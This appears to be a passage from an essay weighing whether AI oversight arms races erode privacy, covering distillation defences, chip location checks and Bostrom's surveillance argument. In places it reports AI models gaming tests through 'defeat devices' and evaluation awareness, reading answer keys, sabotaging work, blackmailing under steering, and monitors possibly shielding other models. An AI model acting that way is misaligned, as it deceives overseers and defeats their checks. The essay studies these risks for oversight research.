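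The advisory asks for closer monitoring of behaviour, such as watching for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, but not for passport checks. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also recommends stronger account verification, apparently as its own suggestion. Verification would make each account more expensive, but a reseller could probably buy verified accounts, as spammers bought accounts that had already passed Google's phone checks.

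Giving suspected copiers worse answers needs no new data, but companies are to do it without telling them, since anyone who knew could switch accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that heavy users now have reason to wonder whether their own answers are worse than they should be. Customers who don't know about a penalty also cannot appeal it. Sharing intelligence could also lead several companies to ban a customer whom one of them wrongly suspected.

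Distillation is the clearest case here of evasion leading to more monitoring. The companies' motive is partly commercial, though, because they are protecting an expensive product. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that AI companies themselves face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

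### Asking a chip where it is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers send them through other countries. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Exporters know only a chip's first destination.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification, and chipmakers to report signs of diversion (Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*). One method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

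c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up, so a chip can look farther away than it is but never nearer. The proof fails if someone extracts the key, and a slow network could make an honest owner look suspicious.

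Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of a distance check on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says the method does not enable government surveillance. That is plausible as long as the check reveals only a rough distance, since these chips mostly sit in data centres. For the same reason, the check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could, for example, use the internet to rent a chip located in Malaysia.

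The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the act. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment that would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by mid-July supporters expected the act to join the Senate's annual defence bill, but it was still a proposal. Smuggling clearly prompted the act, but its supporters also hope it would let American companies sell more chips abroad, because officials could approve exports they would now refuse for fear of diversion.

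### Models that nobody can watch

The account checks work only when people use a model through its developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model privately, with no log, no classifier and no account to ban. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears behind identity checks in June will be available to download by about January.

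That delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to repair flaws. But watching customers more closely would not lengthen it much, except by making distillation harder. Once a comparable model is available to download, the most determined attackers can switch to it, while the company goes on checking everyone else. Stanley predicted much the same about mass surveillance.

A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of training, which works wherever the model runs and requires no information about its users. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as often. But the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which a developer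 cannot remove without making the model much less useful.

Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from harmless knowledge in biology. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models did much worse on questions about such threats, with little loss elsewhere. This effect also held up against attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user who already had the right documents, or an agent that could search for them, could supply what the filtering had removed.

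## How far do the historical cases apply to more capable AI?

The organisations that police spammers, dopers and money launderers did not create them and cannot read their minds. An AI developer does create its models, and can record every number they compute. A pattern that holds among people may therefore fail for AI. The argument that it will hold has five premises:

1. AI systems will adapt to the detectors that watch them.
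2. Overseers will be able to collect more data in response.
3. The extra data will improve detection.
4. Innocent parties will bear much of the cost.
5. The new measures will last.

A harmful ratchet needs all five. If the third were false, for example, developers would learn little by looking deeper and might stop trying.

### An evader that its overseer can retrain

Anti-doping agencies can threaten athletes with bans but cannot take away their wish to win, whereas AI developers can change what a model is inclined to do. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected the answers of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. The model expressed more frustration and broke rules more often, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking,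 even after the same history of rejection. These are preliminary results from one model, but the improvement did not require closer monitoring.

Developers can also change the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to cheat on tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the other misbehavior, even when they still learned to cheat. The University of Sydney similarly changed its rules to allow AI in some coursework.

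Training can also produce evasion that nobody intended. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows the term "defeat device" from car regulation. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Ferrara says an AI system has a defeat device if some cue distinguishes tests from real use, the system behaves differently when the cue is present, nobody has declared the difference, and the difference improves its test results.

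Suppose a model follows its safety rules 95% of the time when it sees such a cue and 80% of the time otherwise. If the cue appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks, the model will follow its rules 93.5% of the time in tests but only 81.5% of the time in use. Training could produce this habit simply because it earned good scores. If graders only see tasks that contain the cue, a model that behaves well only when it sees the cue scores as well as one that always behaves well.

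Ferrara argues that defeat devices have already emerged this way in leading models. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that told the model about its training or gave it signs of oversight, so it is better evidence that models can behave like this than of how often they do. Still, the first premise does not require a model to want to deceive anyone. Deterrence may therefore be less useful, because a habit that training has selected need not depend on the model weighing the penalty. A penalty during training can even select for concealment, as happened when developers penalised visible reasoning.

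Volkswagen's case also suggests a remedy. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An AI developer can test copies of a model, changing one possible cue at a time, as Ferrara proposes, to see which changes alter its behaviour.

Sometimes the developer, rather than the model, evades oversight. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental chat model to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking and revised its rules. The historical cases apply almost directly to this kind of evasion, because the evader is a company with a commercial motive.

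### Who adapts faster?

Sports bodies banned EPO ten years before they had a direct test for it, while the agents in OpenAI's hacking exercises found a way to produce the hidden data within hours. The agents also learned from each other. According to METR's investigation, quoted in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), some ran "self-risking experiments", giving up their own task scores to test techniques that might help the others. Cheat developers do much the same when they risk an account to find out what the anti-cheat software detects.

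A spammer who discovers a trick can sell it to other spammers the same day. A trick that one copy of a model discovers in a conversation normally stays there, because the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) do not change while people use it. It spreads only if the copies share a memory or a message channel, or if the developer trains on the results. Developers can therefore slow adaptation by controlling those routes, and they can update the monitor for every copy at once. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but failed, so this advantage depends on competent security.

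Public institutions move more slowly than AI developers. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, but the accuracy standards for scanning tools took effect three years later, after developers had released several generations of models. Rules that name a particular detector are likely to be out of date when they take effect, but a rule that requires developers to show that their monitoring works could last longer.

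### Complete access without complete understanding

Olah (2021) explains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* why an artificial network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection, and switch parts off to see what changes. If the first recording misses something, they can go back to the same neurons. Different laboratories can also study the same model, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

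*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* makes the same point with a thought experiment about alien AIs that never stop running. Researchers cannot copy them, pause them or rerun them on different inputs, and have to insert electrodes to see their internal states. Police and doping testers face roughly the same limits with people, and are not allowed to use electrodes. A doping tester cannot rerun an athlete's morning without the tester's visit, but an AI developer needs no warrant to run an agent a thousand times with warning of a test and a thousand times without it.

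The second premise therefore fails for a developer examining its own model, because almost nothing remains to collect. It still holds for outsiders such as governments and independent evaluators, who often lack access to a model's activations or usage records and have a reason to ask for more after each incident. A developer's access can also shrink. Anthropic reported that the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models, used more jargon, and was harder to interpret.

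The third premise is more doubtful, because a developer can have every number without knowing what the numbers mean. More measurements can also make detection worse. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 probes, each of which wrongly flags one innocent response in 1,000. If their errors are independent, about 63% of innocent responses will set off at least one alarm. The developer has to know which probes to trust, which takes more than collecting more activations.

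In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, "thought logging", which would produce a running list of what a system believes and wants. But he concedes that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that even imperfect methods may still help evaluators form hypotheses about what a model will do, which they can then test by watching its behaviour.

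If models became able to report their own internal states accurately, developers might have less need to decipher them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that interpretability research would then mainly provide "lie detectors" to check those reports. Oversight would again resemble polygraph testing, though with much better access to the subject. But a model that can observe its own states may also be better able to disguise them.

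### Whose privacy is at stake?

When a developer tests a model in a sandbox with invented files, monitoring it doesn't reduce any outsider's privacy, but in real use the same monitoring exposes whatever people have given the model. Chalmers compares logging someone's use of an AI system to monitoring that person's private conversations or journal. An office agent may also read emails from people who never agreed to use AI, and a coding agent's log may show which employees made mistakes.

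Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, gives its developer more reason to study real use, where the data belong to users and staff. This is the most likely way for an arms race with models to ratchet toward less privacy for people. Better tests would reduce the need to study real use. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest giving models a history of successes and failures before a test, since a fresh copy may not behave like one that has spent hours failing at a task.

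A probe that produces one score and discards the activations exposes less of a conversation than an employee reading it. The fourth premise still holds for users, but how much privacy they lose depends on what the developer stores and who can see it.

### Could monitoring wrong the model?

In 2025 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued that AI safety is in moderately strong tension with AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter for their own sake. Developers confine, deceive, monitor, alter and shut down their models. Doing any of this to a person would need a very good justification, and the same might be true of an AI system that could be harmed. The argument does not assume today's models are conscious. Chalmers notes that few people think current systems have privacy rights, but expects conscious and fully rational ones might. If they did, people would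 have to weigh a system's privacy against the harm that monitoring could prevent.

Long has also stressed that concerns about safety and welfare overlap. His essay *Understand, align, cooperate* points out that people who do not understand a model cannot tell whether it is plotting against them or suffering, so research on its internal states would help with both questions. Jhaveri and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should monitor welfare-like states for safety reasons, whatever the model's moral status. They cite an experiment in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Concern for models' welfare could thus justify deeper monitoring even if no model were evading detection.

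A second reply is that a being can have rights and still be subject to oversight. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what American law should do if some future systems qualified as persons. They compare switching off a system while preserving its weights and state to quarantine or pre-trial detention, which the law allows for public safety under certain procedures. Deleting the system would be much harder to justify. They discuss shutdown rather than monitoring, but their reasoning should also cover monitoring, which is usually milder. The same reasoning would require limits and regular reviews, which monitoring of models now lacks. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) likewise holds that moral consideration is compatible with safe oversight, and recommends reversible edits.

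*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI that is provably not conscious, which would make memory resets and adversarial tests easier to justify. But such a proof needs an accepted theory of consciousness, and none exists. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, doubts the tension between AI safety and AI welfare. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, he argues that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI systems' own welfare.

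The objection may have practical consequences before the philosophical question is settled, because developers use models to monitor other models. Cassel and colleagues tested five models for behaviour that looked like concern for another model. When asked to build experiments that put models in impossible situations, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the subjects an exit 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini also showed more apparent concern for models from their own families.

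A monitor with this disposition might protect the model it was supposed to report. So far there is no evidence that the disposition has this effect, and the researchers saw no agent secretly sabotage an experiment. They could not tell whether concern for welfare caused the behaviour. A developer could still reduce the risk with little effort by using a monitor from a different model family.

### Would the measures last?

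The condition that most consistently favoured withdrawal in the human cases was a burden that many people noticed. Models do not complain to legislators or take their business elsewhere, as people can. But if the monitoring uses no personal data and models have no welfare, it hardly matters whether the monitoring lasts. The developer pays for it and can stop when it is no longer worth the money.

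The fifth premise matters more for users' data, because individual users cannot negotiate over retention as business customers did and may not know how long a company keeps their chats. The fear of blame that keeps emergency powers in place after a crisis could also make a developer reluctant to delete records, since it would look reckless if an attack followed soon after.

AI also differs from the human cases because its oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to relax it. Each new model may reason less in writing or recognise more tests, so developers have to check again whether the old monitor works. Doping control has no close equivalent, because human bodies do not change every few months as models can. Developers may therefore add monitoring just to recover what they could see in the previous model.

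### The case for watching everyone

Those arguments concern the monitoring of AI and its users. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case that advancing technology could require surveillance of nearly everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

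The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

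- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In an ordinary inspection game, a heavier penalty can make up for a weak detector. No penalty will deter the apocalyptic residual, so the detector has to catch almost all of them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 in a world of eight billion. If each made one independent attempt, the chance of missing any given attempt could be no more than about 1 in 11,500 for the authorities to have an even chance of stopping them all.

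Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Governments might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery, so they would need to build the system in advance, though they might leave it mostly unused until it was needed.

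Bostrom's argument is conditional. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and reaches no overall verdict on surveillance. Domestic surveillance also wouldn't protect against every "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, better control of citizens could make war more likely.

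In one reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's examples show that a black ball is conceivable, but they cannot show how likely one is.

The historical cases also cast doubt on feasibility. A system that missed one attacker in a thousand, roughly the standard of Google's spam filter, would still let eight of the 8,000 through. If it also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent people, it would flag 800,000 innocent people a year, about 100 for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

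The most serious objection to total surveillance is that its power could be abused, a risk Bostrom acknowledges. It could help despots stay in power, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A system on standby would carry some of the same risk, because a later government could switch it on. Oppression might also radicalise people, enlarging the group the system was meant to stop.

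Narrower measures would avoid some of these dangers. Bostrom himself suggests licensing amateur biologists, vetting staff at certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a machine at home. Society could also speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. Bostrom considers such steps only partial protection, because they fail if the ingredients are already widely available.

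For AI, the case for universal surveillance therefore depends on what ingredients a weapon requires. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, that is a reason to filter what models learn and, if the weapon requires scarce materials or equipment, to control those too. The case for watching everyone becomes serious only if someone could make the weapon with a downloadable model and common household goods. That case wouldn't depend on anyone having evaded a detector, so it wouldn't show that detection arms races ratchet toward more intrusive oversight.

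### What would settle the doubtful premises?

Developers could test whether deeper access improves detection by repeating the contests in which one team hides a fault in a model and another looks for it. One group of investigators would see only the model's actions and written reasoning, while a second would also see its activations. Both groups would have to meet the same limit on false positives. The contests should include faults that arose during ordinary training, because planted ones may be easier to find. If the second group's advantage grew as models became more capable, the third premise would look much stronger.

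Developers could help show which side adapts faster by publishing how long each new monitor worked before a model got past it and how long the repair took. If repairs fell further behind with each generation, that would be a reason to limit what agents can do, since better monitoring would always arrive late.

An experiment could also test whether concern for other models weakens monitoring. Researchers would show a monitor the same evidence of rule-breaking in every case, but in half the cases tell it that a report would lead to the other model's deletion. Fewer reports in those cases would support the worry about collusion. This result would not show that either model could be harmed, which no agreed test can yet establish.

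The fifth premise depends on what companies do with ordinary users' data when they no longer need it. If they later offer these users shorter storage, or the kind of control that business customers are due to get, while attackers are still active, then the measures are reversible even for people with little bargaining power. If they keep the old records after a replacement works, AI oversight will have followed the same pattern as the banks' cash reports.
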